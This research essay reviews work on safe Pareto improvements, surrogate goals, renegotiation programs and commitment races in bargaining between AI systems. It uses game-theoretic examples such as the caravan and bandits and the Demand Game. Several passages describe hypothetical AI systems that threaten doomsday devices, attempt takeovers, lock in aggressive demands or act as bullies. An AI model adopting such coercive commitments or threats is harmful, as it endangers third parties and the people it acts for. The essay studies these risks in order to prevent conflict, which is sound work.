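DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who submit computer programs that can read each other. A renegotiation program contains an original strategy and an extra step:

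1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the original strategy.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both programs followed their original strategies.
3. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, adopt it. Otherwise, let the original result stand.

In an example from DiGiovanni, systems A and B negotiate over what values to build into a successor. A demands a 50% share for its values. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

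With renegotiation programs, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so they fail to agree. But both then propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, and because the proposals match, they do so. They still fight, but both prefer this fight to the doomsday device.

As a milder fallback, the two sides might agree to simulate a war and honour the result, so that each has the same chance of winning as in a real one. As a historical precedent, DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which one fighter from each side settled a battle, though he says there are important differences.

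### When an agent would choose to renegotiate

An SPI benefits everyone if everyone uses it, but that doesn't show that each agent would choose to. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players who maximise their expected payoff will take part. Adding the renegotiation step to a program changes the result only if the other side has proposed the same improvement, and then neither side does worse. So the step can't leave a player worse off unless the other side treats a program worse for having it. Since the step might also make no difference, the researchers assume that indifferent players will include it.

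Renegotiation can still fail if the two sides propose different improvements. The paper illustrates this with two AI assistants that have to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's principal and 1 to the second's, Slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both principals get 0. Each assistant might insist on its principal's favourite slot and propose it again in the renegotiation.

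DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list several acceptable outcomes, and let the list depend on the other program's list. If the lists overlap, the programs adopt one of the best outcomes they have in common. With some further assumptions, this guarantees each player at least the worst payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. The efficient outcomes here are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them, so each player is guaranteed at least 1.

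To see why the first assistant would accept this minimum, suppose it adds Slot 3 to its list. The second assistant might have been willing to accept Slot 1, which is worth 1 to its principal. Slot 3 is also worth 1 to that principal, so adding it gives the second assistant no reason to hold out. A coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each side on average, would have given the second assistant a reason to refuse Slot 1 and hold out for the toss. The researchers prove that, for similar reasons, renegotiation can't guarantee players appreciably more than the minimum, even over many rounds.

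The guaranteed minimum is only as good as the worst efficient outcome. In the full Demand Game, invading an unarmed country is efficient because the invader gets 5 and can't do better, but the victim gets −5. The guaranteed minimum is therefore −5, which is below the −3 from war, so the theorem rules out war only if one first removes the options that no sensible delegate would choose. Similarly, if giving in completely to a threat would be terrible, guaranteeing that the target will do no worse than that offers little protection.

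The results also depend on some demanding assumptions, which DiGiovanni wants to relax or understand better:

- **Simultaneous commitment.** Players choose their programs independently and submit them at the same time. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need this, but says it requires a more precise check, since an agent that moves first might influence the others.
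- **Beliefs about those who opt out.** Players have to believe that counterparts who decline to renegotiate won't bargain harder against those who are willing to. Such counterparts might, however, rely on something as crude as whether an agent uses SPIs at all, and be tougher on the ones that do.
- **Verifiable counterfactual behaviour.** Each player has to be able to check how the other's program would have responded to a different program. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the other side is demanding more because it has offered to renegotiate.

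The proofs also assume that players know each other's payoffs, whereas in Baumann's models of threats the target must guess what the threatener would lose. DiGiovanni adds that the algorithm behind the minimum needs reworking because other players could exploit its unconditional fallback offer. The 2024 paper called the assumptions about beliefs mild. In July 2026 the researchers toned down some strong statements about how plausible the assumptions are, and they now describe the assumptions about beliefs as arguably strong.

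### What "safe" leaves out

The guarantee is relative to particular original strategies, which might not be the relevant alternative to an SPI. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. In the Demand Game, the parliaments compare the unarmed game with telling their delegates to play the original game as well as they can. But if Aliceland could visibly commit to sending its army, and do so before Bobbesia decided anything, Bobbesia's best response would be to refrain, and Aliceland would get 2. Aliceland might prefer that to the SPI, which gives it 1 on average in the symmetric equilibrium.

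Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss this objection in the robot example. The first owner could ignore SPIs and commit its robot to the project that gives the first owner 5 and the other owner 3. They reply that the other owner might resist this commitment out of a sense of fairness, or to build a reputation for resisting coercion, but would have no such reason to resist an SPI. That may be true of some opponents, but it depends on their psychology and circumstances, which the definition of an SPI doesn't cover.

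DiGiovanni suggests safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that improve on any original strategies, rather than on one default. Renegotiation programs are one attempt at this, since a player can add a renegotiation step to any program, including one that makes an aggressive commitment. But the improvement is still relative to the original programs. If a party starts with a higher demand because it expects renegotiation to make a clash less harmful, the result can be worse than if nobody knew about SPIs.

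Parties may also disagree about which SPI to use, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. They imagine a version of the Demand Game in which the delegates have a second way to demand the desert without an army. If both use it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. Aliceland would prefer an SPI based on this option, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one. If each insisted on its favourite, the result could again be a dispute between armed countries.

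Oesterheld and Conitzer think a player can often do well by accepting whichever SPI the other side wants, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. In a game like this one, any such SPI prevents the war, which benefits both players. A disagreement over SPIs is therefore less dangerous than one over the desert. However, a player who always accepts the other side's choice will tend to get the smaller share of the gains. The minimum payoff from renegotiation partly solves the same problem.

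How often the problem arises seems to depend on the type of SPI. Among the random games for which Sauerberg and Oesterheld found an SPI with altered goals, the players wanted different SPIs only about 3% of the time. For token games with payments, the figure was 18%, because payments let players compete over who gets the gains. These figures assume that both players know what every SPI is worth to each of them, which would rarely be true in practice.

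The guarantee covers only the players, which is its most important omission for s-risks. The people who live in Oesterheld and Conitzer's sparsely populated desert have no payoffs in the table, though they would presumably be glad to avoid a war. In other cases, an SPI could replace an outcome with one that both players prefer but that is worse for everyone else. For example, two AI systems might save resources by simulating a war instead of fighting one, but total suffering might increase if the simulation were detailed enough to contain minds that could suffer.

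None of the papers discussed above states this limit, though it follows from their definitions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld come closest. They describe a scheme in which the players sell an outsider a contract that pays out when their game goes badly, and they point out that the scheme is not an SPI for the outsider, who is making an ordinary bet. They don't see this as a problem because the outsider has no inherent stake in the game, whereas people who live in a war zone do have a stake in the conflict.

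One could widen the guarantee to cover other ways of ranking outcomes. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) defines "safe improvements" for such rankings, in a setting where a third party has a stake in how two others play and can choose their game. Someone concerned about s-risks could rank outcomes by how much suffering they contain and look for changes that are safe by that standard. However, the players might not want such a change, and the main reason to expect AI systems to adopt an SPI is that it appeals to them.

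### Why defenders think SPIs are unusually robust

Many proposals for preventing conflict ask the parties to agree on what a fair deal would be, for instance by adopting the Nash bargaining solution or one of its rivals. But each rule favours different parties in different disputes, and DiGiovanni thinks that even advanced AI systems might fail to agree on one. An SPI doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair, though they do have to settle on the same SPI. If A believes it deserves 50% and B believes it deserves 80%, they can still both prefer a fight without doomsday devices to one with them.

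DiGiovanni also stresses that SPIs such as surrogate goals and renegotiation leave each party's demands the same as in its original strategy. Making AI systems more demanding could cause more conflicts, and making them more accommodating could leave them open to exploitation. Keeping demands the same avoids both problems, so the only effect is to reduce the damage when negotiations fail.

This is a strong argument for SPIs over most other ways of making conflict less costly, but DiGiovanni attaches the condition "all else equal". He means that he is setting aside whether parties would choose different demands because they expected an SPI to be available.

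## Whether cheaper conflict leads to harder bargaining

People with insurance sometimes take more risks because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. An SPI similarly makes a failed negotiation less harmful, so a party that expects to use one may demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this incentive as one of three obstacles to agents choosing SPIs. The other two are disagreement over which SPI to use and the wish to signal aggressiveness.

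The worry has four steps:

1. SPIs lower the cost of failed bargaining.
2. Parties know this when they set their demands or choose their delegates.
3. They therefore bargain harder.
4. More negotiations fail, including some with counterparts who use no SPI.

The last step matters most for s-risks, because a failed negotiation with a counterpart who uses no SPI is still as dangerous as before. If the extra failures all ended in mock conflicts, harder bargaining would move resources from one party to another without causing much suffering.

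### Who notices the lower cost

Conflict is less damaging by design, but this leads to higher demands only if whoever sets the demands benefits from the reduced damage. In the Demand Game, the delegates don't benefit, because they have to treat an unarmed clash as if it were a war.

The parliaments, however, know that the desert is really worth 1 to each country, and they choose the delegates. Suppose that Aliceland can send either its ordinary delegate, who demands the desert one time in four, or a hawk, who always demands it. Bobbesia sends an ordinary delegate. Aliceland's average payoffs are as follows.

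| Aliceland's delegate | If a clash means war | With the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Hawk | 0.75 | 1.75 |

Without the SPI, Aliceland gains nothing by sending the hawk, because the extra wars cancel out the extra victories. With the SPI, it gains 0.75 by sending the hawk. Bobbesia can reason the same way. If both countries send hawks, every meeting ends in an unarmed clash and each country gets 1, which is no worse than what the SPI gave them with ordinary delegates.

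War becomes more likely when Aliceland sends its hawk to a dispute with a third country that has no such agreement. If that country sends an ordinary delegate, the chance of war is one in four, compared with one in sixteen for two ordinary delegates. If it also sends a hawk, war is certain.

Renegotiation programs are more prone to this problem than surrogate goals because they don't change anyone's goals, so whoever sets the opening demand knows how mild a conflict would be.

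### The caravan and the bandits

A small game shows how the second and third steps could work. A merchant sends a caravan through a forest where bandits live. The goods will earn $10, and food costs each side $1. If the bandits leave the caravan alone, they can forage for their food, so the caravan gets 9 and the bandits get 0. If they ambush it with weapons and the caravan gives in, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and the two sides split the other $8, so each has 3 after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures people on both sides, leaving each side with −2.

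Suppose that the bandits usually attack and caravans usually give in. (If caravans resisted at least 60% of the time, the bandits would do better to stay at home.)

Under an SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they had weapons. If the caravan gives in, nothing gets trampled and each side gets 4 instead of 3. If it resists, nobody is hurt, the caravan keeps its goods and gets 9, and the bandits lose only the $1 they spent on food. Both sides therefore prefer that the bandits come unarmed, whether the caravan gives in or resists.

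But the merchant gives the caravan its instructions before it leaves, and the bandit leader decides whether to use the SPI. Assume that the merchant is happy to take part in the SPI and that the bandits always ambush the caravan. The table gives the merchant's payoff first.

| | Bandits don't use the SPI | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant orders the caravan to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
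| **Merchant orders the caravan to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better with the SPI whatever the merchant has ordered, getting 4 instead of 3 or −1 instead of −2. A merchant who realizes this will order the caravan to resist, for a payoff of 9 instead of 4. The only equilibrium is therefore "resist, use SPI", which leaves the bandits with −1. Compared with the original payoffs of 3 each, the merchant gains 6 and the bandits lose 4.

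The SPI makes both sides better off in each outcome, but it also changes which outcome they reach. In the new equilibrium, the caravan refuses every demand, but nobody gets hurt because the bandits have no weapons to punish it with.

That changes if some bandits stay armed, perhaps because they haven't heard of the SPI or don't trust it. Suppose 40% are armed and the merchant has to give one order for all ambushes. Resisting is worth 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 2 = 4.6 on average, and giving in is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6. So the merchant orders the caravan to resist, and 40% of ambushes end in bloodshed, whereas none did before. With these payoffs, resisting is the better order as long as fewer than half the bandits are armed.

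A caravan that could tell armed bandits from unarmed ones would prefer to give in only to the armed ones. But then no bandit would have a reason to come unarmed, so the SPI would fail.

### The same game in other settings

Small changes to the setting can make the SPI's effect good, bad or neutral.

| Setting | Without the SPI | With the SPI available |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits have no other livelihood | 3, 3 | 9, −1 |
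| Bandits can become farmers | 3, 3 | 9, 1 |
| Rangers provide a service and can leave | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Bandits visibly commit first | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| The two sides meet indefinitely | 3, 3 | 4, 4 is possible |

If farming is worth 1 to the bandits, they give up banditry, because robbing a caravan that always resists brings them −1. The merchant still gets 9. Most people would welcome this result, even though the bandits now get 1 instead of 3.

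Another version of the example replaces the bandits with rangers, who keep the forest clear of monsters and demand payment from passing caravans. The payoffs are the same as before, except that if the rangers leave, the monsters reduce the merchant's payoff from the journey to −1. The merchant again plans to resist, so the rangers leave for work worth 1 to them. Without the rangers, the merchant stays at home and gets 0. Together, the two sides used to get 6, and now they get 1. An investor who wants to build a bridge and charge a toll might give up for the same reason.

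The loss in this example is a useful service, so a count of threats carried out would not include it. Taxes and policing also rely on penalties for people who refuse to comply. A technique that let people ignore any penalty with little harm to themselves could weaken taxation and policing as well as extortion.

The bandits can avoid losing out if they can commit first and let the merchant see it. If they commit to the SPI, the merchant will resist and they'll get −1, but if they commit to bringing weapons, the merchant will give in and they'll get 3. So they refuse the SPI, and the outcome is the same as without it.

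The bandits may also refuse an SPI if the merchant only sometimes finds out what they have decided. Suppose the merchant expects weapons and orders the caravan to give in, but will order it to resist on learning that the bandits are unarmed. Coming unarmed gives the bandits 4 if the merchant doesn't find out and −1 otherwise, so they do better with weapons if the chance of discovery is above one in five. In repeated dealings, they might also refuse an SPI so that merchants think they don't mind a fight and offer them better terms.

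Repeated dealings can also make the SPI work as intended. If the same merchant and bandits will keep meeting indefinitely and care enough about the future, the bandits can come unarmed as long as the caravan gives in and bring weapons again if it resists. Each side can then get a payoff of 4 every time. However, this is one of many equilibria, and the players might settle on another.

The most dangerous case is a misunderstanding. If the merchant expects unarmed bandits and orders the caravan to resist, while the bandits bring weapons because they expect the caravan to give in, the two sides fight and each gets −2.

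### Tougher delegates that nobody asked for

An SPI can harden bargaining even if nobody decides to exploit it. Suppose a company tries several AI negotiators and keeps the ones that bring in the most money. If most of its counterparts use SPIs, a tough negotiator's failures will cost the company little, and its successes will stand out. The company might keep that negotiator without wondering why it did so well, and then use it against counterparts who have no SPI. Companies that kept gentler negotiators might lose business to companies with tougher ones.

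A counterpart would find this hard to detect. It could read the negotiator's code and confirm that it follows the SPI exactly, but the code would not show that the company would have chosen a different negotiator if SPIs had never existed.

The transition looks more hopeful in a simple model of selection. Many caravans and bandit groups meet at random, and after each round, the share of each strategy changes in proportion to e raised to the power of its average payoff. Suppose that at first 1% of bandits use the SPI and 1% of caravans resist. Resisting initially becomes rarer because most bandits are still armed. The share of caravans that resist is still below 1% after ten rounds, but rises to 36% after eleven and 99% after twelve. By then, fewer than one bandit group in 500 is armed, so very few resisting caravans get into a real fight.

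The transition is peaceful in this model because caravans respond only to past results. Merchants who read about SPIs might start resisting too early, while many bandits are still armed. Some bandits might also stay armed permanently. Based on this model, gradual selection may be less dangerous than having some parties anticipate an SPI that others haven't adopted.

One way to limit the problem is to fix the delegate's incentives by contract. Two companies could agree to pay their lawyers only according to the altered payoffs of an SPI. If a client then told its lawyer never to give in, the lawyer would lose money by obeying. A company could still hire a more aggressive lawyer, but this would be less of a concern if it used its regular lawyer or couldn't easily tell how aggressive each lawyer was.

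### What a party has to promise

Even if the caravan promises to treat unarmed bandits exactly as it treats armed ones, a merchant can order it to resist both without breaking the promise, and the bandits end up with −1. Concession equivalence, DiGiovanni's condition for targets with surrogate goals, has the same gap when applied on its own, since a target can meet it by refusing both kinds of threat more often.

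The bandits need a stronger promise, that the caravan will respond as it would have if every ambush were armed. This is much harder to check, because it depends on what the merchant would have ordered if nobody had thought of unarmed ambushes.

DiGiovanni proposes two ways to make the stronger promise precise. Both start from the strategy p that a party feeds into the SPI, and both require the SPI itself to leave the demands in p unchanged. They then ask whether the party would have chosen the same p in a different situation:

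- **Participation independence** holds if the party would have chosen the same p had its counterpart not joined the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence** holds if the party would have chosen the same p had it believed beforehand that its counterpart would not join.

Participation independence and foreknowledge independence differ in whether the party knows about the refusal in time to react to it. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart joins, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't. The agent therefore satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

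Under participation independence, an agent's demands don't depend on whether its counterpart joins, so the counterpart can't weaken its own bargaining position by joining. A renegotiation program can enforce this by offering the milder fallback only to counterparts that don't demand more from programs that renegotiate. A counterpart that raises its demands loses the fallback that made higher demands attractive.

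But this is a weak safeguard against moral hazard. When parties choose their programs independently and at the same time, as in the renegotiation model described earlier, neither party's choice can affect the other's. Nobody's demands can then depend on who joins, so renegotiation programs always satisfy participation independence. They would satisfy it even if everyone had raised their demands from 50% to 60% because they expected SPIs to be common.

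### How the 60% demand could cause more conflict

In a hypothetical example of what could go wrong, an agent can demand either 50 or 60 out of a resource worth 100. Nine in ten counterparts would accept a demand for 50, and seven in ten would accept 60. If the negotiation fails, the agent gets 0 from a real conflict or 30 from the mock conflict under an SPI. The agent has to set its demand before it learns whether its counterpart uses the SPI, and counterparts who use it are just as likely to accept as those who don't.

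Without an SPI, demanding 50 is worth 45 on average and demanding 60 is worth 42, so the agent demands 50. If 60% of counterparts use the SPI, a failed negotiation is worth 18 on average. Demanding 50 is then worth 46.8 and demanding 60 is worth 47.4, so the agent demands 60.

| Counterparts using the SPI | Agent's best demand | Negotiations ending in real conflict | The same, if the agent had kept demanding 50 |
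|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 50 | 6% | 6% |
| 60% | 60 | 12% | 4% |
| 80% | 60 | 6% | 2% |

At 40% participation, the SPI works as intended. At 60%, the agent demands more, and real conflict is more common than without the SPI. At 80%, the SPI prevents more real conflicts than the higher demand causes, but it would have prevented twice as many if the agent had kept demanding 50. The agent satisfies participation independence in all three cases, but foreknowledge independence would have kept its demand at 50.

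Researchers disagree about whether SPIs need to satisfy foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni says the precise argument for it is less clear, though some researchers who work on SPIs consider it important. He thinks one attraction is that it limits the damage if an SPI isn't widely adopted. If a developer adds an SPI to its AI but keeps the AI's demands as they would be without one, it at least won't have made conflict more likely with AIs that refuse to join.

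Violating foreknowledge independence can also give others a reason to refuse SPIs, even if joining would not have weakened their position once the demands were set. A merchant who orders the caravan to resist because he expects unarmed bandits would have ordered it to give in if he had known that they would bring weapons. His order violates foreknowledge independence, which is why the bandits gain by announcing early that they'll refuse the SPI. The agent that demands 60% gives its counterpart a similar incentive, because it will demand only 50% if convinced beforehand that the counterpart won't join.

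DiGiovanni presents both definitions as provisional and leaves open which condition counterparts would insist on. Foreknowledge independence might require developers to plan an AI's development more deliberately, so insisting on it unnecessarily could waste their effort. Both conditions cover only what a party demands once it is in a dispute, so a party could satisfy them and still start more disputes because losing one had become less harmful.

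### Why surrogate goals should come first

The safest way to keep demands the same may be to have them chosen by an agent that already has the surrogate goal. The example of Alice's platinum sphere shows why. Suppose Alice would lose 30 on average if she refused to give in to Bob's threat against her life, and he demands only 10, so she gives in.

If Alice adopts the surrogate goal first, she expects to lose the same 30 by refusing when Bob threatens to make the sphere, so she has no reason to become tougher. But suppose she decides how to respond to such threats before she adopts the goal. She doesn't care about spheres yet, so she would lose nothing if Bob made one. She might commit to refusing every such threat and only then adopt the goal. If Bob finds out, he'll threaten her life instead.

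DiGiovanni draws the same conclusion about AI systems. An agent that adopts the surrogate goal first has a stake in the threats when it sets its demands, while an agent that sets its demands first does not. If foreknowledge independence is necessary, it becomes more likely that surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

That would make early mistakes hard to correct. A developer might train an AI system to negotiate aggressively and plan to add a surrogate goal later, but by then other parties would have good reason to distrust it. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, still says only that "maybe" the surrogate goal has to come first, as an example of how early choices could affect whether other agents are willing to agree to SPIs.

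The order is easiest to get right when an agent changes its own goals and makes all its later decisions with the new ones. It's harder when people spend years preparing an AI system to act for them. In a comment that DiGiovanni quotes, Oesterheld imagines instructing an AI, 20 years from now, to manage his resources. It would be a problem if knowing that he would eventually use surrogate goals changed many of his decisions before then, such as how to train his AI systems. DiGiovanni therefore wants to find out which bargaining decisions developers should leave to successors that already have surrogate goals.

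Delegating those decisions might also make the promise easier to verify. A counterpart might only need to check that the developer had changed the AI's goals and handed over the bargaining, rather than work out how the AI would have behaved in a world without SPIs. DiGiovanni also leaves open whether this is enough. Alice would still have to choose how much to care about the sphere while she had no stake in it, so Bob would need to check both that the new goal existed and how strong it was.

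### Ransom, insurance and ritual combat

Human extortion offers some evidence about how people respond when the consequences of a dispute change, though none of it tests an SPI. Kidnap-and-ransom insurance reimburses people for paying a ransom, so it makes giving in cheaper, whereas an SPI makes refusing less harmful. The insurance would presumably make families and employers more willing to pay, and kidnappers would presumably ask for more if they knew about it.

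Insurers have found ways to limit this. *Governing kidnap for ransom* (Shortland, 2017) describes how insurers at Lloyd's of London require customers to keep their policies secret. The insurers also supply experienced negotiators who try to hold ransoms down. The aim is roughly to bargain as if the insurance didn't exist, which is also the aim of foreknowledge independence. But Lloyd's insurers are a small group who lose money if ransoms rise, and AI developers may have no such group to discipline them.

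Studies disagree about whether concessions encourage kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, found little evidence that the policy deterred kidnappings. Kidnappers may choose victims because they are nearby and easy to seize, and some kidnappers want publicity more than money.

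These studies are relevant to whether successful threats invite more threats, which is a danger if a surrogate goal makes threatening more rewarding. They provide little evidence about what happens when the target of a threat loses less by refusing.

Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a closer comparison. Meurs and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Economics*, studied attacks on Dutch organisations. Insured victims paid ransoms 2.8 times as large as uninsured victims did, but they didn't pay more often. MacColl and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay. Insurance thus seems to affect how much victims pay more than whether they pay, although attackers may also demand more from the kinds of organisations that buy it.

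Backups make it easier to refuse a ransom demand, since victims can restore their files without paying. Meurs and colleagues found that victims with usable backups were about 27 times less likely to pay. This fits the third step of the moral hazard argument, that targets become tougher when refusing does them less harm. Attackers responded by also stealing data and threatening to publish it, which a backup can't prevent. When one threat stops working, threateners may look for another that still hurts. A surrogate goal is supposed to avoid this by keeping the target as willing to give in as before, whereas backups make victims less willing to pay.

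DiGiovanni mentions counting coup as a precedent for replacing violence with something milder. Warriors among some Native American peoples of the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy in battle and getting away unharmed. A touch could show that a warrior had been close enough to kill, without anyone dying. But warriors also killed their enemies, and a touch didn't settle a dispute under terms both sides had accepted in advance. The honour was also a reward in itself, so the custom may have encouraged young men to go on raids they would otherwise have skipped.

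## Commitment races and commitments that others can exploit

An agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes other bargaining commitments, which gives its developer a reason to act early. Agents also have a more dangerous reason to hurry, because the first to make a demand it can't withdraw may force the other side to accept it or fight. Research on bargaining could cause some of the conflicts that researchers hope to prevent if it makes this advantage better known or easier to use.

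### How the race starts

In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, generalised this into a warning about AI. He considers agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences, ignoring how the situation arose. These agents are bullies, since they threaten anyone who seems likely to concede and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, since they give in to credible threats unless this would damage their reputation too much, so a bully that faces one gains by committing first.

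An agent commits "first" in this sense if it commits before learning about the other's commitment, regardless of which commitment comes earlier in time. An agent that commits on Tuesday can beat one that commits on Monday if the Monday agent predicted the Tuesday commitment and adjusted to it. Thinking about an opponent can therefore put an agent in second place, which gives it a reason to commit before thinking very much.

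A simple example shows when it helps to commit quickly. Suppose two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource worth 100. If both do this, they clash and get nothing. If both wait, they split the resource equally. If one waits and then finds that the other has locked in 60, it accepts the remaining 40.

| | B locks in 60 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
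| **A waits** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

These payoffs have the same structure as Chicken. If q is the chance that B locks in its demand, A can expect 60(1 − q) from locking in and 50(1 − q) + 40q from waiting. Locking in is better if q is below 20%. If each system thinks the other has a one-in-ten chance of locking in, both will lock in and are certain to clash.

Making a clash worse reduces the temptation to lock in but doesn't remove it. If each side loses 100 in a clash, A still does better by locking in when q is below about 7%. Larger demands increase the temptation. With demands of 80 and a clash that is again worth 0, A does better by locking in when q is below 60%.

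Disaster can happen even when neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

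Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit before they are wise enough to do it well, because each gains individually by committing sooner, although all of them would benefit from learning more first. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, but he answers that an AI can adopt a drastic commitment by changing its code, that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and that humans do behave this way where there is no government. He described his claims as weakly held and wasn't certain that the problem is a big one. They rest on reasoning and anecdotes, with no experiments.

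### A promise to back down

An obvious remedy is for each system to commit to demanding 60, with an escape clause that withdraws the demand if it clashes with the other side's. If both systems include the clause, they withdraw and start again, and perhaps end up with 50 each. If only A includes it, B gets 60 and A gets 40. If neither does, they fight.

Those are the payoffs in the table above, with "leave out the clause" in place of "lock in" and "include the clause" in place of "wait", so the systems are still playing Chicken, now over whether to include the clause.

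A visible escape clause can also invite higher demands, as DiGiovanni points out. If A will always withdraw and take whatever is left, B may as well demand 99 instead of 60. A could limit this by refusing to go below 50, but that refusal is an unconditional commitment, and it leads to conflict if B refuses to go below 60. A cooling-off period before any commitment becomes binding would let each side see what the other had chosen, but they could then race over which commitments to confirm.

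Another approach is to assume that some commitments will clash and try to limit the damage. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent could resist the pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the scheme might keep a small overlap between demands from causing a disaster.

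With graded penalties, two systems might each demand 51 points of a 100-point resource. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47, so they lose only 6% of the resource. The extra half-point discourages greedy demands. Without it, a system could demand 70 in the hope of meeting one that gives in, and it would do no worse against all others than with a modest demand.

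The damage rises quickly as the demands grow. If both systems demand 60 under the same rule, each ends up with 20, and if both demand two thirds, neither gets anything. Graded penalties therefore help with small disagreements but are nearly useless for large ones.

### Partial commitments and refusing to look

An agent usually has more options than locking in a demand or waiting. In DiGiovanni's 2026 model of bargaining, two agents, Alice and Bob, each eventually commit to a program. The program determines what the agent demands and what it does if bargaining fails, and it can take the other agent's program into account. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept, and otherwise fight unless she gets at least 50%.

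The model divides time at a point T, when both agents first know which program the other has committed to. After T, the programs bargain. Before T, each agent can do three things at any moment:

- commit to some limit on which program it will use
- open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments
- prepare, for example by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit

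A partial commitment settles some decisions early and leaves the rest open. Alice might hand her remaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, or publish a rule that her AI must bargain impartially and let outsiders audit it. She gets some of the benefit of moving early without choosing a number before she understands the dispute. But partial commitments can also be aggressive. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a vow never to accept less than half.

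An agent might also refuse to look at what the other has done. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove to Bob that she will. Before she can, Bob could lock in a demand for 60. If he could get 50 by asking for it, and would get nothing from a clash, he does better by locking in 60 only if he thinks the chance that she'll give way is above 5/6. She can't give way to a demand she doesn't know about, so she may be able to deter him by closing the channel through which she would learn of it and letting him see that it is closed. In a game of chicken, a blindfold similarly protects a driver against an opponent who might throw out his steering wheel, as long as the opponent knows about the blindfold.

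DiGiovanni warns that it is risky for Alice to close her channel because Bob might close his too. Each would then choose a program without knowing the other's. If Alice won't accept less than 50 and Bob won't accept less than 60, they will fight, even though both closed their channels to protect themselves.

Unusually, the model doesn't assume that the agents predict each other correctly. The 60% game has an equilibrium in which each side locks in one time in five, so they clash only 4% of the time, but agents with mistaken beliefs could clash every time. DiGiovanni considers dropping the equilibrium assumption one of the most important starting points for a good theory of AI bargaining. His model leaves out reputation, private information and commitments that others only half believe, though he expects that including the last two wouldn't change which interventions look most promising.

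### Whether studying commitment speeds up the race

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how AI systems might make binding commitments in a world with several powerful AIs, notes that credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone but can also make threats more efficient. An AI that can prove what its code will do can prove that it will share a resource, or that it will destroy the resource unless it gets 60%.

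Research could make matters worse by drawing attention to the advantage of moving first. An AI system that has read about commitment races might conclude that it should commit immediately. Kokotajlo gives an example from his own life. When he learned about updatelessness, a way of making decisions that resembles committing to many things at once, he resolved to follow it from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't bind himself. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly things would have gone if she had been able to make any threat credible.

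Supporters of the research reply that the same tools allow conditional cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the players can read each other's code, each can submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. Neither can then gain by switching to a program that defects. The survey adds that, according to standard theories of international relations, states struggle to avoid war indefinitely mainly because they can't reliably commit to peace. They also spend heavily on arms and on monitoring one another.

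A distinction in DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) weakens this reply. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma agree on which outcome they want and only need a way to reach it, whereas players in a dispute over a resource want different outcomes and use commitments, among other means, to get them. Better verification clearly helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the 60% game it could help or hurt, because a system that can verify a demand immediately will avoid a clash, but its speed also makes the other system more confident that locking in a demand will work.

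Another concern is that commitments made through simple automatic mechanisms may become credible first. The survey notes that such a mechanism can be transparent even if the agent that built it is not, as with nuclear control systems that the Soviet Union presumably built so that sensor readings alone could trigger them. AI systems themselves are much harder to interpret. Scientists have mapped the connections between all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still can't explain most of what it does. Humans may even be better at judging one another's honesty than independently trained AI systems will be, because humans share an evolutionary history.

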